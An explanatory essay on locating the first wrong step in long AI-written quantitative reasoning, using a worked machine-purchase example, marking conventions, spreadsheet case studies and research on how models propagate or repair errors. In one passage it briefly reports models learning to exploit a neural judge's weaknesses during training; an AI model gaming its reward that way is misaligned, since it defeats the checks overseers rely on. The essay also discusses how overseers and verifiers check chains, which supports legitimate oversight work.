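# Finding a Single Wrong Step in Long Quantitative Reasoning by AI

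## Chains of reasoning, their steps and the people who rely on them

AI systems now write out long calculations and arguments that people use to make decisions. A firm may ask such a system whether a machine is worth its price and receive an answer with several pages of working. One false line can make the answer wrong even if every other line is sound, and the person acting on the answer seldom has time to check them all. Localisation is the task of identifying the first wrong line. A reader with ten minutes can then check that line, rather than search the whole text as they would have to if told only that it contained an error.

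### Language models and chains of thought

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It calculates a probability for each token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next, based on the text so far, then selects one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. It does this calculation with a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers set the weights. In pre-training, the developer gives the model billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. In post-training, the developer refines the model for use, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and an algorithm makes rewarded outputs more likely and others less likely.

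Pre-training on text scores a model on how well it predicts the next token. Accurate statements are often good predictions because much of the training text is accurate, but the score measures only agreement with the text.

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before or along with its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, described it as a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language that lead to the final output. In one of their illustrations, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example in its prompt gave only a question and its answer. When the example also showed the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

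Writing the steps down helps for a fairly mechanical reason. A standard model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so a model that has to answer at once has very little in which to solve a long problem. Intermediate steps buy it more. They also stay in the text, where every later token can draw on them, much as a person doing long division on paper does not have to hold the remainders in memory. (A false intermediate result stays in the text too, and later tokens can draw on it just as easily.)

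Wei and colleagues also saw a benefit for readers, since a chain of thought suggests how the model might have reached its answer and gives people a chance to find where the reasoning went wrong. They cautioned that nobody could yet fully characterise the computation behind an answer, so the chain that accompanies an answer may not closely match the process that produced it.

In 2022 researchers had to show a model worked examples to get it to write a chain of reasoning. Developers have since trained models to write these chains unprompted, and call them reasoning models. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the first results that gave the company confidence in scaling up this training came in mid-2023. Three years later, he describes reasoning models as a rapidly growing part of the economy.

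People still disagree about whether "reasoning" is the right word for what AI models do. John Pavlus, in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), takes reasoning to mean reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from each other. Pavlus contrasts a critique by researchers at Apple, who called the models' thinking an illusion, with the gold medals that such models later won at the International Mathematical Olympiad and the famous open problem that one of OpenAI's models solved in May 2026. Someone deciding whether to trust a particular calculation doesn't need to settle this dispute, because a false line in the calculation is false on either view.

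Here, a step is one numbered or separable claim or calculation in a chain. Models often don't number their steps, and a long chain may contain revisions and abandoned attempts, so a person or program usually has to divide the text into steps before anyone can identify the wrong one.

### Training on final answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI, gives an unusually full account of how to train a reasoning model. The simplest version of the method, which produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, starts with a pre-trained model and questions whose correct answers the developer already knows. The model has to write its reasoning between two markers and then give its answer. For a mathematics problem, the answer must appear in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a short program can compare it with the known one. For a programming problem, the developer runs the code against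 test cases. The reward depends only on whether the answer is correct and whether the response keeps to the required layout.

The model attempts each question 16 times, and the algorithm compares the attempts with each other. It takes the reward r of each attempt, subtracts the average reward of the group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

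Suppose all 16 attempts follow the layout and four of them end in the right answer. Each of those four then has an advantage of about +1.7, and each of the other twelve has an advantage of about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make text like the four more likely and text like the twelve less likely. The formula also has a term that caps the effect of any one adjustment and a term that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself.

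This is outcome supervision, which rewards only the correctness of the final answer, though the reward for layout departs slightly from this definition. Process supervision instead rewards or penalises each step. Outcome supervision gives every line of an attempt the same advantage, so it encourages a false line when the attempt ends correctly and discourages a correct line when the attempt fails.

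DeepSeek's researchers left the reasoning unconstrained because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They also avoided using a second neural network to judge reasoning tasks, because they had seen models learn to exploit such a judge's weaknesses during large-scale training. A rule that compares two numbers is much harder to exploit. As training progressed, the chains grew longer, and the model increasingly reconsidered its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had taught it to.

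The method needs a reference answer, which is an answer supplied as correct. A firm asking a model whether to buy a machine doesn't have one, so it can't use the check that was used to train the model. It can only check the model's chain of reasoning.

### The overseer

The overseer is the person or institution that must decide whether to rely on a chain, such as a finance director considering a purchase or a regulator reviewing a company's safety calculation. The overseer did not write the chain but is accountable for the decision.

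More and more people are in this position. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented the company's new models as "a new standard for professional work". A professional who uses these models gets finished-looking work quickly, but checking it thoroughly can take longer than producing it did.

Overseers can generally read only part of what a model writes. The final phase of training for DeepSeek-R1-Zero allowed up to 65,536 tokens for a single attempt. At the usual estimate of three-quarters of an English word per token, that is about 49,000 words, which would take more than three hours to read at 250 words a minute. Checking the calculations would take longer. Most chains are far shorter than this limit, but an overseer may have several to review in a day.

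Some of the text may also never reach the overseer, because developers have an interest in preventing distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the reasoning that another company's model writes. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, also from November 2026, describes protecting "exact reasoning traces" as important for cyber safety.

An overseer can delegate the reading to a verifier, a model or program that judges a chain written by another. The short program that compares boxed answers during training is a very simple verifier that checks only the last line. More advanced verifiers read the steps. The overseer must then decide how far to trust the verifier, which is easier than judging the chain directly only if the verifier is reliable or its verdict is easy to check.

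### Eight steps and a machine

A small example makes the difficulty concrete. A manufacturer is considering a machine that would cut the cost of each unit it makes. The finance director asks a reasoning model whether to buy, supplies the figures, and receives this chain:

1. The machine costs $1,000,000, payable now.
2. It makes 40,000 units a year and saves $7.50 on each, so it saves $300,000 a year.
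3. Maintenance costs $7,500 a month, which is $60,000 a year.
4. The net saving is $300,000 − $60,000 = $240,000 a year.
5. The machine lasts six years, and at an interest rate of 8% the six-year annuity factor is 4.62288.
6. The present value of the savings is $240,000 × 4.62288 = $1,109,491.
7. The gain is $1,109,491 − $1,000,000 = $109,491.
8. The firm should buy the machine.

The annuity factor is the value today of receiving one dollar at the end of each year for six years, when money earns 8% a year: 1/1.08 + 1/1.08² + … + 1/1.08⁶ = 4.62288.

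Step 3 is wrong. Twelve months at $7,500 come to $90,000, not $60,000. With the right figure, the net saving is $210,000 a year and its present value is $970,805. That is $29,195 less than the price, so the firm would lose money by buying. The $30,000 error in one step changed the result by $138,686 and reversed the advice.

The other steps are in order, in the sense that each does correctly what it sets out to do with the numbers it receives. $300,000 less $60,000 really is $240,000. The annuity factor is right to five decimal places. A director who distrusts the most technical-looking line, looks up the factor in a table and finds that it matches will come away reassured, and will have learned nothing about step 3. Rechecking steps 6 and 7 on a calculator has the same effect. (There are also things that no amount of reading the chain would settle. The price, the number of units, the saving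 on each and the monthly maintenance bill come from the firm, and if one of those is wrong the working can be perfect and the advice still bad.)

The director can check every step in a chain of eight. The example is short so that the reader can see all of it at once. The same false line would be harder to find at step 212 of 400, in a chain that also forecasts demand and works out the tax.

### Why fluent writing is no evidence

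Steps 2 and 3 each turn a figure that the firm supplied into a yearly total, in the same flat and confident tone. The $60,000 in step 3 is wrong, but it is a round number of a believable size. The wording doesn't reveal the mistake, so a reader has to multiply 7,500 by 12 to catch it.

Polish in a person's writing is slight evidence that the content is correct. People often hedge or leave a gap when they are unsure of a figure, and a clean document suggests that someone has reviewed it. Readers therefore learn to trust smooth prose, but smoothness is a poor guide to whether a language model's text is correct. A model generates false lines by the same token-by-token process as true ones, so a false line can read just as smoothly.

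Developers also work on readability separately from correctness. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek first trained the successor model, DeepSeek-R1, on thousands of examples written in a conversational style, then added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. The reward made the chains easier to read but slightly lowered the model's performance. DeepSeek kept it because people prefer text they can follow. Readability also helps oversight, since an overseer could do little with a chain in two languages. But the reward depended only on the language of the words, so a chain with $60,000 in step 3 would have scored as well as one with $90,000.

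Wei and colleagues warned in 2022 that there was "no guarantee of correct reasoning paths". Models are far stronger now, so mistakes are rarer, but they still occur, and a reader who has just read forty good chains in a row will probably read the next one less carefully. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this danger as over-reliance, in which users trust incorrect outputs because they are presented fluently and confidently. It concludes that people still need to verify what the systems produce in fields such as medicine and finance.

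### What the overseer needs to know

How an overseer with little time can find the step that determines the conclusion depends partly on what counts as a wrong step. The $240,000 in step 4, for example, is false even though the subtraction that produced it is correct. It also depends on how far a false figure carries through later steps and how often a model corrects its own errors along the way. Finally, it depends on whether the written steps are the ones that produced the answer, because correcting a step that played no part in the conclusion would achieve little.

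Other questions concern the help an overseer can get. Would models make fewer such mistakes if training rewarded correct steps, and who would label the millions of steps this requires? Can another AI system find step 3 unaided, or does it do well only when somebody gives it the right answer first? A calculator would reject 12 × 7,500 = 60,000, but the chain never wrote that multiplication down, so it is unclear what the calculator would check. In a formal proof, a program checks every inference, but it may miss whatever people leave out when they translate the problem into formal language. A second AI system could argue against the first and point the overseer to the disputed line, which would help if an honest objection is easier to judge than a clever false one. If the director has an hour for 400 steps, somebody has to choose which ones to read.

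## What counts as the wrong step

In the machine example, the figures in steps 3, 4, 6 and 7 and the advice in step 8 are wrong, but only step 3 introduces a mistake. Distinguishing it from the other steps takes a few definitions, and researchers who mark chains of reasoning don't all use the same ones.

### The first error and the steps that inherit it

The first error is the earliest step that commits to a false claim. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) used this definition to label 237 AI-written solutions, each in numbered steps, to 79 hard physics questions. The claim can be false about the problem, about the relevant physics or mathematics, or about the solution's own earlier reasoning. In the machine example, the first error is step 3.

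Step 4 is locally valid, meaning that its result follows from its inputs. Its result of $240,000 is still false because it relies on an earlier false step, which makes it an inherited error. Steps 6, 7 and 8 are also locally valid and contain inherited errors. Step 5 is locally valid but inherits no error, because the machine's life and the interest rate don't depend on maintenance.

Inherited errors don't need to be diagnosed separately. If the director replaces $60,000 with $90,000 and reruns the later steps using the same methods, their results will all be correct. But a reader who checks each step only for local validity will accept seven of the eight, including the recommendation to buy.

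### Faults that are not errors

Rounding is usually harmless. If step 5 had rounded the annuity factor to 4.62, the gain in step 7 would have been $108,800 instead of $109,491, and the advice would have been the same. Yeadon and colleagues accept a final answer that matches the known one to the precision the problem warrants. They don't accept a match produced only by heavy rounding, so 0.18 does not automatically match 0.175.

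A claim may be true even if its justification is omitted. Step 5 gives the annuity factor without showing the six fractions behind it, and step 8 omits the rule that the firm should buy whenever the gain is positive. Yeadon and colleagues don't mark a plausible claim as wrong just because its support is missing. Mathematical proofs need a stricter rule, since the point of a proof is to justify its conclusion. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts grade 1,860 steps that AI models wrote for olympiad-level problems, and told them to mark an unfounded leap as incorrect. When a model wrote that one case followed "by a similar argument" to another, the experts had to check that it did.

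Exploration that the model later drops is not an error either. Suppose that after step 2 the model tries a cruder test, the time the machine takes to earn back its price. It divides $1,000,000 by $300,000, gets 3.3 years, notes that this ignores interest and maintenance, and moves on. Every line is true. Now suppose it wrote 2.3 years instead. That claim is false, and because it comes before step 3, it is now the first error in the chain. It is also a repaired error, one that a later step corrects or abandons before the conclusion. A director who learned only the location of the first error would fix the 2.3, see that the advice didn't change, and might stop looking.

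### The break-even point

A decisive error is one whose correction would change the decision. In the machine example, the director can work out exactly where the decision changes. With maintenance of M dollars a year, buying pays if

(300,000 − M) × 4.62288 > 1,000,000

Dividing $1,000,000 by 4.62288 gives $216,315, the net saving the machine must produce each year to cover its price. Maintenance can therefore cost up to $300,000 − $216,315 = $83,685 a year before the advice reverses.

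An error in the maintenance figure is decisive when $83,685 lies between the written figure and the true one. The true figure is $90,000, so the $60,000 in step 3 is decisive. Writing $70,000 would be decisive too, because the chain would show a gain of $63,262 and still lead to a recommendation to buy. Writing $85,000 would be an error but not decisive, because the chain would still lead to the correct advice, which is not to buy. If the bill had really been $5,000 a month, $60,000 would have been right, and writing $70,000 would not have changed the advice.

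The size of a mistake is therefore a poor guide to whether it matters. Writing $120,000 instead of $90,000 is as large a mistake as the one in step 3, but it does not change the decision. Near the break-even point, even rounding can change the decision. With maintenance of $83,600 a year, the full annuity factor gives a gain of $391, while the rounded 4.62 gives a loss of $232.

Many real errors are not decisive. Yeadon and colleagues found 24 solutions with a correct final answer and a wrong step, and each of those steps is a trace error. Eight were in explorations or were repaired before the conclusion, seven were in side claims, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that did not change the answer. Only two invalidated the argument for the answer. In one of these, the question was partly about whether a resonance frequency of a violin falls when the player fits a mute to the bridge.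 The model correctly answered "down", but gave the falling amplitude as the reason, when the actual cause is the added mass.

### Marking the same chain in different ways

In first-error marking, the marker identifies the first wrong step and does not judge the rest. In a looser version, the marker identifies the first *major* mistake, which allows them to skip trivial slips but requires them to decide what is major.

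Pandit and colleagues also had their experts judge every step. They rejected "error carried forward", the practice in some school examinations of giving credit for correct work on a wrong number. In their instructions, if step 1 states that 1 + 1 = 3 and step 2 adds 5 to get 8, both steps are incorrect. They took the idea from mathematics competitions, where a solution must be right throughout to earn full marks. Later steps are incorrect only if they depend on the error, so step 5 of the machine example still counts as correct.

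*AudioProcessBench* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which covers AI reasoning about sound recordings, uses a rule in between. A locally valid step still counts as correct if it only restates the position so far, but not if it takes the earlier error as fact and builds on it. In the machine example, steps 4, 6, 7 and 8 all build on the $60,000, so the result is the same as under the strict rule. The two rules would differ if the chain included a step after step 3 that said only "so far we have savings of $300,000 and maintenance of $60,000". Zhao and colleagues also told the AI models that produced their initial labels to ignore a false claim if neither a later step nor the final answer used it, whereas Yeadon and colleagues count such claims as errors.

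| Convention | Steps marked wrong in the machine example | A wrong payback period that the model then drops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First error (Yeadon and colleagues) | 3 | Becomes the first error |
| First major mistake | 3 | Probably ignored |
| Strict (Pandit and colleagues) | 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | Wrong |
| Wrong if it builds on the error (Zhao and colleagues) | 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | Ignored |
| Error carried forward | 3 | Wrong |

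One bad multiplication therefore leaves the chain with either seven or three correct steps out of eight, depending on the convention. A percentage of correct steps means little to an overseer who doesn't know which convention the marker used. The director can use the first error to see where to start correcting, and strict marking to see which figures not to copy into another document.

### JPMorgan's risk model

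Cases from outside the laboratory are messier, partly because they usually contain several faults. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase's chief investment office lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay. The bank tracked the office's risk using value at risk, roughly the most it should expect to lose on 95 trading days out of 100. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported that the bank, in its own inquiry, partly blamed a spreadsheet formula that made this figure too low.

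According to an anonymous case study by Forensic Legibility, the formula divided by the sum of two numbers when it should have divided by their average. The sum is always twice the average, so the calculated market volatility was half the correct value. In an invented example where a price moves from 100 to 110, dividing the change by the average gives 10/105, or 9.5%, while dividing it by the sum gives 10/210, or 4.8%.

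This error is as clear as the one in step 3, but it is much harder to tell whether it was decisive. InvestmentNews' *Hardy har VAR* reports that the bank first gave an average value at risk of $67 million for the quarter and later revised it to $129 million. The halving may not account for all of this near-doubling, because the formula was only one weakness in the model that produced the first figure. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)* quotes a US Senate subcommittee's finding that the model contained untested components and relied on people to load trading data by hand every day. Measuring the formula's effect would require rerunning the model with only that line corrected.

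The answer also depends on which decision is being examined. A higher figure might have shown that the office was over its risk limit, but it is less certain that the traders would then have held a smaller position. *JP Morgan's 'London whale' losses spark VAR debate* reported that some experts thought value at risk was not to blame for the losses, while others thought it contributed. Forensic Legibility's case study puts more weight on the bank's earlier decision to let the office propose changes to the model that measured the office's own risk. That may well have been the more important failure, but a search for the first false claim would miss it because it was a bad decision rather than a false claim.

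### Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that growth in advanced economies averaged −0.1% a year when public debt exceeded 90% of GDP, compared with 2.8% when debt was between 60% and 90%. A budget plan that the US House of Representatives passed in 2013 cited their paper as its only evidence on how high debt affects growth. In *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (2013), Herndon, Ash and Pollin recalculated the −0.1% figure from the original spreadsheet and got 2.2%.

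The mistake that became famous was a formula that averaged lines 30 to 44 when it should have gone down to line 49, which dropped five countries. Reinhart and Rogoff acknowledged it. Herndon and colleagues objected to two other things as well. The calculation left out several early post-war years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand. It also gave every country equal weight, whether the country had spent nineteen years above 90% or only one. Their recalculations make it possible to correct one fault at a time:

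| Calculation | Average growth with debt above 90% |
| --- | --- |
| All three faults present | 0.0% |
| Only the omitted rows corrected | 0.3% |
| Only the excluded years corrected | 1.4% |
| Only the weighting changed | 1.7% |
| All three corrected | 2.2% |

(A small copying error accounts for the remaining difference between 0.0% and the published −0.1%.)

Restoring the omitted rows moves the result by only 0.3 percentage points. Growth would still have appeared to collapse, from 3.0% in the band below to 0.3%, so the paper's message did not depend on this famous error. The other two faults distorted the result much more because they worked together. With the early years left out, New Zealand had only one year above 90%, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. Equal weighting then made that year a seventh of the result. Restoring the missing years raises New Zealand's average to 2.6%, and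 weighting by years makes 1951 one of 71 observations. Either change removes most of 1951's effect on the result.

If we start instead from the correct 2.2% and introduce any one of the three faults, the result is 1.9%. By this test, the omitted rows matter as much as the weighting. The three separate effects add up to 0.9 points, but together the faults lower the result by 2.2 points, so there is no neutral way to divide the error among them.

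It isn't clear that the weighting was an error. Herndon and colleagues call it inappropriate, but they acknowledge a possible argument against giving Britain's nineteen years nineteen times the weight of New Zealand's one, since successive years in the same country tend to resemble each other. Reinhart and Rogoff replied that the criticism was unconventional. A marker looking for a plainly false step would choose the spreadsheet range, which nobody disputes was wrong but which mattered least. The machine's price fixes its break-even point, but nobody had written down how large a fall in growth would justify cutting public debt.

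### Why the first error is easier to define

A marker finds the first error by reading from the top and checking whether each step is true. To find the step most responsible for the conclusion, the marker also has to work out what would have happened without each error, which depends on what else stays fixed. Suppose the machine chain had a second error in step 5, which used the annuity factor for seven years (5.20637) instead of six. Correcting only the maintenance would leave a gain of $93,338, and correcting only the factor would leave the original gain of $109,491. The advice is wrong, but it reverses only when the director corrects both errors, so neither is decisive alone.

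Yeadon and colleagues chose to mark the first error because they considered causal importance a second, less reliable judgment. In an example they gave their markers, a solution misreads a height as 2R in step 2 when the problem says R, then makes a separate mistake in step 7 that determines the answer. The markers had to choose step 2. An overseer would probably rather know about step 7, so ranking steps by their consequences is a separate task.

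There is still a practical argument for starting with the first error. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *InT* that later errors are often consequences of the first, so fixing it may remove them. They tested a small model on 334 mathematics problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts. The model compared a failed attempt with a human solution, identified the first wrong step and wrote a replacement. It succeeded 0.07% of the time when it continued from the original wrong step and 1.56% of the time when it continued from the replacement. That is a large relative improvement, but the model still failed more than 98% of the time. On problems this far beyond a model, it usually makes another mistake after the first is corrected.

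Even with a simple definition, experts often disagree about where the first error is. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of markers named exactly the same step only 43% of the time. The largest source of dispute was exploration, which one marker may read as a false claim and another as an idea the model was only trying out. Omissions are also hard to locate, because a missing case does not appear in any step. Pandit and colleagues adopted a convention for this. If the proof as a whole overlooks a case, the marker faults its last step, and if only an intermediate result does, the marker faults the step that states that result.

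The machine example could divide markers in the same way. Eight months of maintenance at $7,500 a month comes to $60,000, so one marker might read that figure as a multiplication error and another as an unstated assumption that the machine runs for eight months a year. Both would choose step 3 as it is written. But if step 3 gave only the monthly bill and the $60,000 first appeared in the subtraction in step 4, one might blame step 4 for using a false number and the other might blame step 3 for leaving out the assumption.

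## How one error spreads, fades or gets repaired

The mistake in step 3 of the machine example reached the recommendation because no later step corrected it. Reasoning models sometimes go back and correct themselves, so the chance that a long chain ends with a false result depends on how often the model makes mistakes and how often it repairs them.

### The compounding formula

Suppose each step is right with probability p, whatever happens in the other steps. Two steps are then both right with probability p × p, and a chain of n steps is flawless with probability

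pⁿ

At 99% accuracy per step, the chance that a chain of 100 steps has no errors is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance is 92% for a chain of eight steps, like the one about the machine, and under 2% for 400 steps.

Setting pⁿ equal to one half and taking logarithms gives the length at which a flawless chain becomes as likely as not:

n = ln(½) / ln(p)

This comes to 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%.

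The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in 2023 that this arithmetic means language models are bound to fail on long outputs. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small gain on a short test, but it lets a model complete a chain ten times longer.

### Adding repair

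Let r be the share of mistakes that the model repairs before it reaches its conclusion. A step then leaves a lasting error with probability (1 − p)(1 − r), and the chance that a chain contains no lasting error is

[1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ

| Accuracy per step | Repair rate | Chance of no lasting error in 100 steps | Length at which the chance is one half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 0 | 37% | 69 steps |
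| 99% | 0.9 | 90% | 693 steps |
| 99.9% | 0 | 90% | 693 steps |
| 99.9% | 0.9 | 99% | 6,931 steps |

Repairing nine mistakes in ten has the same effect as making a tenth as many. The formula is a simplification because it ignores the harm a model does when it "corrects" a step that was right, and it counts unrepaired errors that would not change the decision.

### Where independence fails

Both formulas wrongly assume that every step is equally risky and that mistakes are independent. One reason these assumptions fail is that some questions are harder than others, so mistakes cluster in some chains and leave more of the others error-free. If half of a model's chains contain no mistakes and the other half are 98% accurate per step, the average accuracy is still 99%, but 57% of its 100-step chains are flawless rather than 37%.

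Risk also varies within a chain. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that a few key decisions carry most of it. They replace pⁿ with

(1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where k is the number of key tokens, e_key is their error rate and e_non is the much lower error rate of the rest. Applied to steps, a 400-step chain might have ten key steps that are 95% accurate and 390 routine ones that are 99.99% accurate. It is flawless 58% of the time. A uniform model with the same average accuracy gives 58% too, so having two rates makes almost no difference at a fixed length. The difference appears when the chain grows. If an 800-step chain still has only ten key steps, the chance slips to 55%, whereas the uniform model gives 34%.

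The result therefore depends on whether the number of key decisions grows more slowly than the length of the chain. Arbuzov and colleagues infer that it does from studies of other questions, such as how many tokens depend on distant text, and acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together. Slower growth is plausible for a valuation that rests on a handful of assumptions, but less so for a long proof in which every line needs a new idea.

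### Errors that lead to more errors

Dependence can also make things worse. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time.

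Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong. The more wrong totals the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. Increasing model size reduced the loss of accuracy caused by a long record, but not the loss caused by errors in it. A likely reason is that pre-training rewards plausible continuations of a text, and the most plausible continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake.

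Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier total was wrong. This is encouraging for chains produced over many turns, but it is weaker evidence about a single long chain. The software removed these models' reasoning from earlier turns, and the models did not refer back to their earlier answers, so each turn was close to a fresh start. In a single long chain, a model at step 212 still has the previous 211 steps in its context.

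### Planting an error

Researchers measure repair directly by planting an error in a chain and letting the model continue. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, did this with 13 models and school mathematics problems. Each model had to finish a solution after receiving its first few steps, which sometimes included a false sum. In another version, the researchers changed the units partway through, for instance from 240 minutes to 14,400 seconds. They used 100 problems for each kind of change.

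| Model | Correct answers before and after a planted arithmetic error | Correct answers before and after a change of units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral 3B | 80% → 22% | 83% → 50% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% → 39% | 85% → 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% → 61% | 87% → 80% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99% → 96% | 100% → 93% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% → 92% | 99% → 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% → 99% | 100% → 98% |
| Average of all 13 | 96% → 78% | 95% → 86% |

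(The letter B stands for billions of weights. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of their models.)

Small models usually carried the false sum through to the end, while large ones usually recovered. Size helped much less with unit errors, but that comparison is less reliable than it looks. Many of the questions did not say which unit the answer should be in, so some answers marked wrong gave the right amount in an unexpected unit. For example, 14,400 seconds is the same as 240 minutes. A real unit error, such as treating a monthly bill as a yearly one, changes the amount.

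The models also differed in how visibly they repaired an error. Gemini 3 Flash labeled a planted $89 a typo and replaced it with $33. Mistral Large, given the same problem, wrote that it would correct any mistakes and then gave $33 without mentioning the $89. An overseer reading that chain would find two figures for one quantity and have to work out which one the model had used.

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports a larger test on nine open-weight reasoning models. The researchers took each model's own correct chains of thought, cut them off at five points from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes, ranging from a harmless rewording to a false mathematical fact or a wrong step written by another model. Each model continued every altered chain eight times, and the researchers counted a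 recovery if at least five answers were right.

When a wrong step came 10% of the way into a mathematics problem, the smallest model (1.5 billion weights) recovered on 82% of problems and QwQ-32B on 99%. The smallest model's recovery rate rose to 93% when the wrong step came 90% of the way in, probably because the chain contained most of the solution by then. On logic problems, the researchers planted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. QwQ-32B still answered correctly 99% of the time after five wrong steps, while the smallest model's accuracy fell from 63% after one to 46% after five.

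Recovery usually began with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait". About 15% of sentences in undisturbed chains expressed doubt, and the share jumped just after a planted change, then returned to normal within about five sentences. Rewording a chain in a more assertive style removed much of this doubt and lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, even though the content stayed almost the same. A developer who edits a model's reasoning to read better may therefore also remove the doubt that leads the model to correct its errors. Recovery also took extra text. A wrong step made chains 9% to 32% longer for eight of the models and almost five times as long for the ninth.

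These recovery rates are probably too high to use as r, because Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that all nine models had already solved. Some of the planted steps may also have been correct. Their printed example of a wrong step correctly restates the condition of a puzzle about putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number. But the rates for planted false facts were similar, so this flaw alone can't explain the result.

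### A model's own errors are harder to catch

A more serious problem with planted errors is that the model did not make them. A planted false sum is often a line the model would have been unlikely to write, which makes it easier to detect. The model's own mistakes are lines to which it assigned a high probability, and it may well do so again when it checks its work.

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training chains contained artificial errors, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The models learned to spot artificial errors but often missed natural ones, which the researchers collected from versions of the same models trained only on correct chains. On Sudoku, a version of Qwen2.5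 recognised 94% of the artificial errors and 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, it recognised 78% of the natural errors but corrected only 40%, and in a quarter of its failures it repeated the same wrong step.

For multiplication, the program that generated the artificial errors could reproduce at least 95% of each model's natural errors exactly. Wu and colleagues conclude that the context in which a model makes an error matters as well as the error's form. This may be why reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts teaches self-correction better.

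Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the ability to see an error from the tendency to act on it. Tsui gave 14 models, none of them reasoning models, the same false statement in two positions: in the user's message, or at the start of the model's own answer. The blind spot is

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

The self-correction blind spot averaged 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut it by 89.3%, so the models could often correct these errors but did not do so unprompted. Tsui traces this to training examples that almost never show anyone correcting a mistake. Training one model further on 5,306 reasoning examples, many containing corrections, reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

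Tsui measured the improvement on errors that came from outside the model, which may explain the apparent conflict with Wu and colleagues. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and showed them to the same models as someone else's work, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Models correct work more readily when it is presented as someone else's, but they still miss errors that they lack the knowledge to recognize.

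Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found a similar contrast in four open reasoning models. They planted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning that precedes the answer. On school mathematics problems, the three models derived from DeepSeek-R1 gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases while the mistake stood uncorrected in the reasoning. They corrected it openly in fewer than 6%. (Whether those written steps had produced the answer at all is a separate question.)

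Such rescues were rare when no error had been planted. Phan and colleagues report a highest recovery rate of 1.9%, but that is out of all problems, and the model reasoned through most of them correctly. Among the chains whose reasoning ended in a wrong result, the rate is 11%, and it ranges from zero to 9% for the other models and problem sets. These figures exclude mistakes that a model corrected during its reasoning, so they measure only how often a model recovers at the last moment.

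### Voting at every step

Another approach is to repair each step before the next one begins. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this approach on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves, and their system made all of them correctly.

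For every move, the system asks a language model for the next step and gives it only the information needed for that step. It repeats the request until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer comes up with probability p and there is a single wrong alternative, the right one wins with probability

pᵏ / [pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ]

At p = 99%, a lead of three votes leaves about one error in a million moves, so the whole solution has a 34% chance of being flawless. A lead of four raises this to 99%. The system also discards badly formatted replies, because formatting errors often accompany reasoning errors, and these errors may recur across samples.

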